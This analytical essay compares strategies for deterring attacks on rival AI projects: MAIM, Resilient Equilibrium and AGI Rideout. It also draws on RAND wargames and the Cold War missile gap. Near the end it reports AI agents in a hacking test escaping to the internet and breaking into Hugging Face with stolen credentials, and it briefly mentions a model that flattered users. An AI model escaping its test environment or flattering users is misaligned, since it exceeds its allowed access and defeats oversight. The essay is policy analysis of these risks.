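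The paper claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In a TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents wrote more cautiously that they expected it to become the default. This second claim fits the evidence better. The United States and China can probably damage each other's AI projects, but a threat deters only those who expect someone to carry it out. Companies in both countries are building enormous data centres with no visible fear that a foreign government will disable them.

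Hendrycks and colleagues do not think that MAIM would remain stable without help. They want governments to:

- tell each other what the rungs of the ladder are, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war;
- keep advanced chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats may not deter;
- improve their means of cyber sabotage, so that they do not have to use missiles;
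- build large data centres far from cities;
- allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from data centres running ordinary services;
- agree not to fortify data centres against attack.

They compare the last measure to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. The standoff is meant to last until such arrangements can replace it, not for decades.

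### Seeing what a rival is doing

To sabotage a dangerous project in time, a state first has to notice it. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China can watch each other well enough. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.)

Arnold points out that the things easiest to count, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials even though the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency can report them, and from any of many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. More spying could make things worse, because an agent who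 can monitor a laboratory's progress can often also steal its methods.

A state could therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. If each side knows the other might make such a mistake, each has a reason to attack first.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones, because dangerous projects are presumably rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is running one, and that its opponent's intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it is and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. About two alarms in three would then be false. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, only about one alarm in six would be false.

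The number of states watching also matters, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to be at risk if any one rival finds it unacceptable. If four states each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless project unacceptable, the chance that at least one would do so would be 34 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce the danger. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a government that has prepared the means of sabotage and told its officials to regard it as a normal response seems more likely to act on a false alarm than one that has done neither. The inspections that would help most are also the least developed part of MAIM. Arnold notes that the AI inspectors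 have not been invented yet and might arrive too late.

### Where the red line would be

A threat also needs a clear trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be useless as a red line because nobody agrees on what it means. They instead propose "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development done entirely by AI systems.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond once they detected it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If those projections are wrong, they say, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier red line.

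Recursion is a better threshold than AGI, but Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads suggest that laboratories are approaching it gradually. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside when AI was doing all the research and human supervision had become a formality.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" also work without defining the word. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly warns that an exact red line lets an opponent see how close it can safely go.

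These comparisons are less helpful than they look. A recursion would take place inside a company, where it would be harder to see than a blackout, and unlike parties arguing in court over what was reasonable, the two governments would have no court to settle their dispute. A vague red line would leave them unsure both what the rule was and whether anyone had broken it.

### Whether the threat would deter or provoke

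*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, March 2025) argues that even a credible threat of sabotage might not stop a determined rival, because a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage took place. This objection has influenced later proposals more than any other. Abecassis makes much the same argument.

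Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a state values winning at 100, and racing lowers its payoff by 10 whether or not it wins. If stopping is worth 0 and successful sabotage does no harm beyond ending the project, the state should race unless sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. The table shows how that threshold changes if successful sabotage brings a further penalty, or if stopping has some value.

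| | No further penalty | Further penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is worth 0 | 90% | 64% |
| Stopping is worth 30 | 60% | 43% |

MAIM could therefore deter a determined state without near-perfect sabotage, but only if the state also faced a further penalty or had more to gain from stopping. The penalty would have to come from the upper rungs of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest. Stopping is worth most to a state if its rival stops too, which requires a verified agreement.

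Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Sabotage and the cost of defending against it would slow the project. If the state hardened its facilities and refused to negotiate, this would confirm to its rivals that its intentions were hostile, and they could consider stronger measures. The second argument is weak because a state that simply feared sabotage would also harden its facilities, so the hardening would tell its rivals little about its intentions.

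Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates two other objections from the RAND commentary. One is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is compatible with the claim that sabotage is easy, because the two sides have different targets in mind. A single training run may depend on one or two very large sites, while a country's whole capacity to build AI is spread over hundreds. An attacker might well stop the run and still leave its rival able to start again.

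The other objection is that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could probably block the attack. The threat of attack would then give states a reason to speed up their work and hide it. Mazarr and his colleagues feared this would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories with near-paranoia.

The commentary also calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the aggressor is the state trying to dominate everyone else. They expect international norms to shift towards this view, much as they shifted to accept MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the ethics, but the sabotaged state will decide whether to retaliate, and it is unlikely to see itself as the aggressor. If Beijing ruined an American company's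 training run, the company would say it had been building a better product, and Washington would probably believe it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that some states might skip the lower rungs of escalation. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### Whether states would make the threat at all

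Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists critics at RAND, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* identifies four claims behind MAIM, the first being that superintelligence leads to world domination. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, the critics at the institute, doubt that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead, because the two countries are probably only months apart.

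Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state whose AI began improving itself could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". AI companies' hopes for such an advantage are poor evidence that it will happen, but better evidence that foreign governments will worry about it. The argument requires only that governments worry, since Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

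Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubt that governments have the foresight to threaten sabotage over something so speculative. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and that military cyber units prepare attacks on it. That makes the lowest rungs of the ladder very plausible. It is weaker evidence for the higher ones, because a president or a Politburo has to believe the analysts and then approve an open attack on another nuclear power.

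### How far the nuclear comparison holds

MAD works because each side can retaliate even after the worst attack the other can make, so neither gains by attacking first. MAIM relies on each side being able to attack first and succeed. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from the futility of a first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used MAD only to help explain MAIM. They see MAIM as closer to the long American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and say critics are wrong to test it against the conditions for nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney had objected, for instance, that a state might not know who had sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the prospect of losing the project deters states whoever is responsible.

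This is a fair answer about attribution, but if MAIM doesn't work like MAD, then eighty years without nuclear war are no evidence that it would be stable. The Iranian case is not very encouraging either. Iran kept enriching uranium after the Stuxnet software wrecked some of its centrifuges, so the sabotage delayed the programme without deterring Iran from pursuing it. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to threaten the United States with.

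MAIM has a further difficulty that MAD does not. If China disabled the leading American project and kept its own, it would take the lead, and the United States would have the same reason to fear a Chinese monopoly that China had to fear an American one. Sabotage by one side would therefore invite sabotage by the other until both had lost their projects or agreed to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch that would stop both projects together, but the two governments would have to build it in advance.

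### Whether to harden the data centres

Unlike the proposals that follow, MAIM asks states to leave their data centres vulnerable. Nuclear strategy provides arguments both for protecting them and for leaving them exposed, since silos that protected missiles made a surprise attack less attractive, while shields over cities looked like preparation for one.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a data centre to a city held hostage, whose exposure keeps its owner from trying to dominate others. The RAND researchers see it as more like a missile in a silo, which tempts an enemy to attack as long as it is exposed. Which comparison fits better depends on what the data centre is about to produce. If it will soon produce a decisive advantage, protecting it takes away the rival's last chance to prevent defeat. If AGI will bring large advantages that a rival could tolerate, protecting the data centre only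 removes a target.

A state that believes AGI will be decisive will find a rival's hardened data centre alarming, even if that belief is wrong. In practice, governments may not be able to choose how vulnerable their AI industries are to attack. Mueller notes that making the American industry vulnerable enough to reassure Beijing would be hard, because it is large, partly redundant and owned by several private companies.

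### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller's chapter starts with a state that wants to develop advanced AI without being attacked. He argues that a war over AI will happen only if a leader has a motive to attack and deterrence fails. Most writing on the subject is about the motive, so he concentrates on deterrence and sorts the available measures into three approaches.

"Protect and preempt" means making an attack look unlikely to succeed. A state can intercept attacks, hide or harden its facilities, or keep enough spare capacity that no single loss is crippling. It must pay for this before anyone knows whether an attack would have happened, and an enemy can look for whatever is unprotected. Mueller adds that protection does not deter an attack that costs almost nothing to attempt. If each cyberattack has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts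 succeeds is 64 per cent.

The "preempt" half of the name refers to striking the rival's means of attack first. Mueller includes it for completeness and warns that it could start a major war.

"Threaten and respond" means deterring an attack by threatening to retaliate. The United States already pays for armed forces that can fight China, so this may be cheaper than protecting everything. But attacking an AI project would probably put few of the attacker's own people at risk, and the threat of retaliation in kind against its AI projects may not be enough. A state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own weaker project in order to destroy the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, but the more severe the threat, the harder it is to believe that the leader would carry it out after a minor attack. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large bombardment of American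 or Chinese data centres, but they are unlikely to deter sabotage of a training run that could be mistaken for an accident.

Mueller's second approach is incompatible with MAIM because the United States would promise to punish sabotage, which is an accepted way to keep the balance under MAIM.

"Reassure and reward" aims to prevent an attack by making peace more attractive. Leaders weigh attacking against the alternative, and Mueller cites Japan, whose leaders began a disastrous war in 1941 because they found the alternative intolerable. The United States might offer joint development or technology exchanges, or be more open about how it intends to use AGI. All such offers face the commitment problem. Mueller therefore recommends benefits that continue only while both sides behave well, and warns that a country's reputation changes slowly. Racing hard makes reassurance more difficult, but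 slowing down might not earn much trust.

A state will want to combine the three approaches, but some of their measures conflict. Sharing technology reassures a rival but also helps it attack. The forces needed to make a threat credible frighten the state they are meant to deter. Mueller identifies several measures that serve one approach without undermining the others. Spare capacity threatens nobody, though companies may resist paying for it. He thinks the ability to trace a covert attack to its source is desirable without reservation. He suggests starting with these two measures, exercises in which experts play the attacker and search for weak points, and talks between Washington and Beijing about dangers they share. He also recommends a step that costs nothing: the American government should stop exaggerating what AGI could do to its rivals.

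Mueller is fairly optimistic that deterrence will hold, since wars between states have been rare for 80 years and leaders seldom take large risks knowingly. He worries most about small covert attacks, which seem to carry little risk but can escalate. That concern seems right to me, and it counts against MAIM, whose lower levels of escalation consist of such attacks.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

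Mazarr combines several of these measures into a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It differs most from MAIM in that the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington could adopt this promise as official doctrine and use new AI capabilities with restraint, to avoid seeming intent on subjugating anyone. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for such promises to solve the problem on their own, but he sees them as a base for further agreements, such as one on keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

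He would also have the United States collect as much intelligence as it can on other countries' AI, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important element is resilience. It would begin with the AI industry, through concealment, dispersal, active defence and spare capacity. It would then extend to the whole country, including better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, and public training on how to cope when systems fail. An attacker should conclude that the United States would survive and could retaliate in many ways.

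The strategy follows from Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will come gradually and unevenly. A system might be far better than people at programming but of limited use in biology. Discoveries would still need testing, and products would still need factories. There would then be no single moment when one country had a chance of complete dominance, or when the other had a last chance to prevent it. He thinks a series of smaller emergencies is more likely, such as a home-made pathogen, an attack on a power grid or an AI system that escapes control, and bombing another country's data centres would prevent few of these.

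If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, Resilient Equilibrium is clearly better than MAIM. But if it is sudden, a promise not to attack could be worth very little to a state about to become defenceless, and Mazarr accepts that one side may believe a sudden change is coming even if he doesn't. He thinks the evidence of gradual progress will calm leaders, and for now it may be doing so, since he finds that neither country's officials act as though defeat were imminent.

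Two of the elements could also work against the promise. Gathering as much intelligence as possible on China's laboratories requires the kind of spying that Arnold thinks will provoke the laboratories' owners. "Not falling decisively behind" is a stable goal only if both governments are content to be roughly level. If each feels safe only when it is ahead, the investment that reassures one will alarm the other, whatever they have promised.

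Hendrycks and Khoja's warning about hardening, that an opaque, heavily protected race would lead to panic, also applies here. Mazarr wants both concealment and transparency, but he does not explain where the United States should stop hiding its AI facilities and start showing them.

### AGI Rideout

In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller published the most recent of these strategies, which they call AGI Rideout. They want the United States to be able to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. The plan is not meant to win the race or slow it. They propose making the AI industry more resilient, as Mazarr does, and developing countermeasures to new AI-enabled weapons quickly enough that a rival who has them cannot exploit them for long.

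An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the concrete measures. The United States would harden and disperse AI infrastructure, build in redundancy and protect key staff. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad, and a new Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures. The Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office would help coordinate the work.

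Dispersing computing power among several sites makes a country less likely to lose most or all of it in an attack. Suppose an attack has an even chance of destroying any site it is aimed at. A country with all its computing power at one site has a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. If it divides the same computing power among five sites and the enemy attacks them all, the average loss is still half, but the chance of losing at least four sites is only 19 per cent and the chance of losing all five is 3 per cent. Dispersal therefore suits a country whose aim is to avoid disaster, but it helps much less if all five sites run the same software with the same flaw, since one cyberattack could then disable them together.

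The review argues that the proposal for an intelligence centre is contradictory. According to its summary, Frelinger and Mueller criticise MAIM because states cannot tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they rely on the centre to spot dangerous applications of AI in time. I think the contradiction is only apparent for physical weapons, because building, testing and deploying a drone swarm or a missile shield leaves traces that a laboratory advance does not. It is real for cyber weapons, which an enemy could develop and store without anyone outside noticing.

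The reviewer also questions the claim that Rideout would be cheap, because spare data centres and tighter security would cost money and slow American companies down. How much the delay matters depends on whether one thinks a lead of months will be decisive. RAND's pentathlon paper gives one reason to accept the delay, since a country that absorbs AI failures well may overtake its competitors.

The most serious objection in the review is that the defender may not be able to produce countermeasures about as fast as the attacker produces new weapons. If a rival's AI improved itself so quickly that it produced three new weapons for every one the defender countered, the defender could protect all its data centres and still fall further behind every month. Nuclear weapons would then be its main protection. Rideout is therefore a risky strategy unless Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence.

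### How the proposals differ in a crisis

The strategies make different demands on what a government can see, who has to act, and how far its rival has to cooperate.

| Proposal | What a state must be able to observe | Who moves first in a crisis | What happens if it fails | Does it need the rival's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | How close a rival is to superintelligence | The state that fears the project | It goes up the ladder or accepts the rival's success | Not for sabotage, but for inspections and limits on hardening |
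| Protect | Its own weak points | The attacker | It absorbs the damage and rebuilds | No |
| Threaten | Who carried out an attack | The attacker | It retaliates or loses credibility | No, but the rival must believe the threat |
| Reassure | Whether the rival is keeping its side of a bargain | The state that offers the first concession | The rival may have gained technology or access | Yes |
| Resilient Equilibrium | AI progress in general, misuse, and the source of attacks | The attacker, who breaks a promise | It absorbs the damage and can retaliate | For mutual promises, but not for resilience |
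| AGI Rideout | New military uses of AI | The attacker | It absorbs the damage and develops countermeasures | No |

MAIM is the only complete strategy here that calls for the frightened state to attack first, though Mueller's "preempt" option, which he does not recommend, does so too. Attacking first makes mistaken intelligence much more dangerous. If American agencies wrongly reported that a Chinese laboratory had begun a recursion, the United States might, under MAIM, sabotage a harmless project and end up in a confrontation with a nuclear power. Under Rideout, it would spend money on defences it did not need.

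If the report was correct and the recursion would bring a decisive advantage, MAIM does better than Rideout. MAIM would give the United States a chance of stopping the recursion, while Rideout would leave the country relying on its defences and its nuclear deterrent. A government's choice should therefore depend on how likely it thinks a decisive advantage is and how good its intelligence is. Both are uncertain enough at present that I would rather governments invest in resilience than in sabotage.

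The proposals that don't need a rival's consent are the easiest to begin. The United States could disperse its data centres, improve its ability to trace attacks and prepare to sabotage Chinese projects without asking Beijing. The drawback of starting with MAIM is that the United States could threaten sabotage immediately but would need China's cooperation for the inspections and agreements that would make such threats safer. Hendrycks and Khoja think that fear of sabotage would push states towards that cooperation. It might, but in the meantime both sides could attack without being able to check whether an attack was justified.

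Rideout can also go wrong if a rival misreads it. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* observes that Chinese leaders might take American hardening for preparation to break away and dominate. They would be less likely to misread a programme limited to backups, repairs and better detection than one that moved the country's most advanced AI project into a mountain. Washington could also explain the programme in advance and suggest that China do the same, since American leaders have little to gain if China thinks its own laboratories are about to be attacked.

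## How belief in the prize changes decisions in a crisis

Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, but no government has yet faced a crisis over AGI. The nearest things to evidence are exercises in which people play officials for a few hours and older crises in which a government misjudged a rival's lead.

### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". In a post introducing the first published results, RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 two-hour sessions over the previous year, each using one of nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders logged more than 1,400 player hours, an average of roughly 13 people a session.

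*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six of these sessions. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the participants recommend a response to the president. They first hear from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

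Participants discussed courses of action that their staffs had supposedly prepared. Many favoured investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations so that the companies could grow faster. Some wanted to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Other options included slowing China's programme and seeking an understanding with Beijing.

Participants who thought AGI would give the first state a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and wanted it so quickly that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American AI, even if those steps made relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an agreement.

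The first group would have bypassed the procedures most likely to catch a false report. A company that wants public money has a reason to call its model AGI, and a decision by the Chinese Communist Party does not prove that Chinese engineers can meet a 12-month deadline. Participants recognised the problem and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI would bring a durable advantage, but those who already believed it would were the least inclined to wait for the assessment.

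The exercise can't show that the belief caused the aggressive recommendations. People who already favoured confronting China may have been more willing to believe that AGI would be a decisive prize. A stronger test would brief some groups that AGI's advantages would last and others that they would fade, then compare their recommendations.

The scenario's China also differs considerably from the real one. A $200 billion programme would be about 25 times the size of the national AI investment fund that China set up in 2025. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities. RAND aimed to prepare officials for a crisis, not to predict one, so an unlikely scenario is a fair choice. But participants had to accept at the outset that Beijing was sprinting for AGI, which is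 one of the main things real officials would have to establish.

### Breakwater and the question of attack

Participants in Two Moonshots responded to news of a rival's progress. A later RAND game, Breakwater, directly addresses whether a state would attack. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026), the game covers attacks on a competitor's "AI ecosystem" by military force, cyberwarfare or other means outside normal peacetime conduct. A state might attack to secure its own lead or to keep its rival from reaching AGI first.

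RAND designed the game to explore when competitors would take such action, how their beliefs about the speed and direction of AI progress would affect the risks they accepted, and what would stabilize or destabilize the rivalry. RAND describes the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. They may suggest that a particular belief makes players more aggressive, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a real attack is.

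Breakwater would be a good way to test Burdette and Demelash's claim that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Researchers could give one team AGI early and vary how soon that team expects its rival to catch up. If the claim is right, the team should attack more often when it expects to lose its monopoly soon.

### What American players cannot show

A real president would come to an AGI crisis with years of briefings, an election to think about and advisers with reputations to protect. The participants in a two-hour exercise have none of these, and nobody dies if they choose badly. This could make them bolder than real leaders, though it could also make them more cautious, since colleagues are watching and no public is demanding action. Participants also have less time to change their minds than President Kennedy, who used much of the 13-day Cuban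 missile crisis to move away from the air strike he had at first favoured.

Exercises of this kind provide even less evidence about Beijing. The Chinese programme in Two Moonshots is scripted, so no Chinese decision-maker responds to what the participants recommend. Other games include a team that plays China, but a team of Americans can only act out American ideas about China. If they expect Beijing to be desperate for AGI, the game will appear to confirm it. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has now run hundreds of simulations, some with international partners. Foreign players help expose American assumptions, but they cannot replace people who know how the Politburo makes decisions.

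The organisers' assumptions matter too. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game academics have run since 2019 in which players act as government leaders and company executives. Axios reports that six years of play support the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The players' choices are some evidence, but players in a game about an AI race have already been told that there is a race. Such games are more informative about what players ask for when they are unsure. In Two Moonshots, players asked for a way to check technical claims.

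### Kreps and Brundage on speed

If uncertainty is what makes a crisis dangerous, getting through the uncertain period quickly might be safer. Sarah Kreps argues this in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, but Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that speed itself is the danger.

Kreps calls the uncertain period the "pre-AGI zone". She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and systems with some of its properties sooner. Governments can count a rival's missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. Each government is therefore likely to assume the worst about the other, and the longer this lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal misjudgement.

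She also expects AGI to help prevent crises once it exists. It could forecast the economic damage from sanctions, for example, or how a rival would interpret a blockade. Governments and companies would run their own forecasting systems but agree on common tests and formats, so that both sides of a dispute would start from similar expectations.

Brundage expects that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable task that can be done on a computer, better and more cheaply than people. He argues that nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably and that competition pushes developers to release them anyway. Companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but now outside testers often get between a few days and a few weeks to test them. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their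 safeguards if others did.

As armed forces adopt the same technology, Brundage fears a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than any person can intervene. He also expects terrorists to use AI to make biological weapons, and thinks people could lose control of an advanced system altogether.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If it arrives by 2027, hardly any of the uncertain period is left to shorten. If it is 15 to 30 years away, there is time to agree on the safety standards Brundage wants.

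If, for illustration, the chance of a war caused by misjudgement were 1 per cent each year, an uncertain period of 20 years would carry a total risk of about 18 per cent. Cutting the period to five years would reduce the total to about 5 per cent if the yearly risk stayed the same. But if the rush raised the yearly risk above about 4 per cent, the shorter period would be more dangerous. Kreps's case therefore depends on the yearly risk rising less than fourfold when the period is cut to a quarter of its length.

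Her historical evidence comes from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and clashed over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Uncertainty contributed to all three crises, but it was often about intentions. Before the Korean War, Moscow misjudged whether the United States would fight for South Korea, and an exact count of American bombs would not have corrected that.

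In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame with 580 players to test whether uncertainty about technology leads to pre-emption or restraint, and whether certainty leads to aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Fear of a weakness in their own cyber defences gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but it did encourage them to delegate or automate the decision to launch, which could lead to an accidental war. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because players who thought they could exploit a weakness in the enemy's systems planned more aggressive attacks. A state's belief that its own AGI can disarm a rival is the same kind of confidence.

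Kreps also assumes that the arrival of AGI would end the uncertainty. But without an agreed threshold, governments could argue for years about whether anyone had crossed it. If one state clearly had, its rival would know that AGI had arrived but not what that state meant to do with it. Better forecasts might not help either, because a government that knew exactly how far it could push a rival without causing a war might push that far.

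Her most important assumption is openness, meaning that governments will be able to see one another's test results and the scale of their computing, even if the methods stay secret. She admits that a state hoping for a temporary edge might hide its progress, and that an open state could then fall behind. Belief in a decisive prize makes such secrecy more attractive. Her argument also depends mostly on openness, and a slow programme could be just as open as a fast one.

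Brundage's weak point is his timetable. He also predicted that AI would be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was too early for coding, because people at Anthropic were still reviewing and supervising much of Claude's work in 2026. His evidence that companies cut corners is better. He argues that if testing had become shorter because companies were better at it, they would be fixing more of the detectable faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered its users.

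The inference from careless companies to a flash war is weaker, because armed forces would have to let machines attack without human approval. Brundage accepts that military purchasing is slow and that officers prefer to keep people in control, but he expects competition to erode this caution. In the flash crash, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes, and the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades. Officers have a reason to resist the pressure to automate, because they could not reverse a missile strike in the same way.

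On present evidence, Brundage has the stronger case as long as the leading projects are secret, because speed then adds danger without giving anyone a clearer view. The two differ much less in their practical advice than in their conclusions. Both want ways to track large concentrations of computing power, and Brundage would also have developers notify others before major releases.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

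The United States spent just over four years in something like Kreps's uncertain zone after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have ten such missiles ready in 1958 or 1959 and 500 within about three more years. Many politicians and journalists concluded that the United States would soon face a "missile gap" and might not survive a surprise attack.

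In August 1960, US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have by mid-1961. The air force expected about 200, the CIA 150, and the army and navy about 50, though they were all working from much the same evidence. The air force, whose missile and bomber programs would benefit from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest number. All the estimates were far above the true figure of about four.

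President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large missile force, but he could not say so publicly without revealing the flights. The planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so believers in the gap could argue that the missiles were somewhere else. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2. John F. Kennedy, who had warned of the gap since 1958, made it an issue in his presidential campaign that year.

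Satellite photographs settled the question of how many missile launchers the Soviets had. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the secret Corona programme photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Analysts knew to look along railway lines because the Soviet missile was so large that it had to travel by rail. By September 1961 they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

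The correction came too late to stop the build-up. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build land-based missiles faster. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

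Better information also did not reassure everyone. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that American nuclear forces were far superior, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to offset his shortage of long-range ones. The truth reassured American leaders, but revealing it made the Soviet Union look weak and contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Openness about AI could have the same effect on a country shown to be further behind than its rival had thought.

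An "AGI gap" would be harder to disprove, because a satellite cannot photograph what a model has learned. There may also be less time to disprove it, since officials who believed China would have AGI in 12 months, as in Two Moonshots, could not wait four years for better evidence.

Even those who believed in the missile gap mostly wanted to build weapons and protect bombers, not to attack. They expected enough American forces to survive to retaliate if the country acted in time. Leaders who expected a rival's AGI to take away their means of retaliation would not have that reassurance, even if Fearon is right that their expectation would be mistaken.

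### If escaped AI agents entered a rival's network

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agents were taking a test of their hacking skills when they found a way onto the internet. In pursuit of the test's objective, they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face.

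If the agents had instead entered the control network of a Chinese electricity company when Beijing believed an American laboratory was close to AGI, Chinese investigators would have seen intruders using stolen passwords and previously unknown flaws. They would expect to see the same in an American military operation. They would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident, a deliberate operation disguised as an accident, or the start of an attack.

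Washington would find it hard to prove that the intrusion was an accident. If Beijing asked about it on the first day, the laboratory might not yet know that its agents had escaped, and American officials might honestly deny any involvement. Once the laboratory found out, the officials would have to admit that the agents were American, and to Beijing it would look much as if they had lied and been caught.

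The best evidence of what the agents were trying to do would be in the laboratory's records, but sharing those records with Chinese investigators would also reveal how the laboratory tests and trains its most advanced models. The laboratory would want to hand over as little as possible, and Beijing would wonder what it had withheld.

Real accidents also make false ones more believable. After the Hugging Face incident, a government that wanted to explore a rival's power grid could claim that a test had gone wrong, and its rival would know that it could. Investigators might look at what the intruders did after getting in. Agents trying to pass a test should have no reason to hide software in the grid's controls for later use, whereas a military unit would. But agents could try to keep their access in case they needed it again, and a military unit could hold back until it was ready to attack.

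CSIS describes a similar problem, in which leaders have to judge whether a cyber disruption is a signal, preparation for an attack or the attack itself. Belief in the prize could change how they respond even if it did not change how they read the evidence. Suppose retaliating against an accident would do China 1 unit of harm, while waiting during a real attack would do 9. China should retaliate only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent. If its leaders believe that an attack would help the Americans gain permanent dominance, they might put the harm from waiting at 99, and the threshold would fall to 1 per cent. Leaders who thought an attack 5 per cent likely would wait in the first case and retaliate in the second.

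The danger of nuclear war has the opposite effect. If it raised the harm from retaliating by mistake from 1 to 11, the threshold would return to 10 per cent even for leaders who believed in the prize. They might still choose a response that seemed too small to risk nuclear war, such as disabling the laboratory's data centre. Under MAIM, that would be a recognised step on the escalation ladder. Washington, knowing that the original intrusion was an accident, would see an unprovoked attack on an American company.

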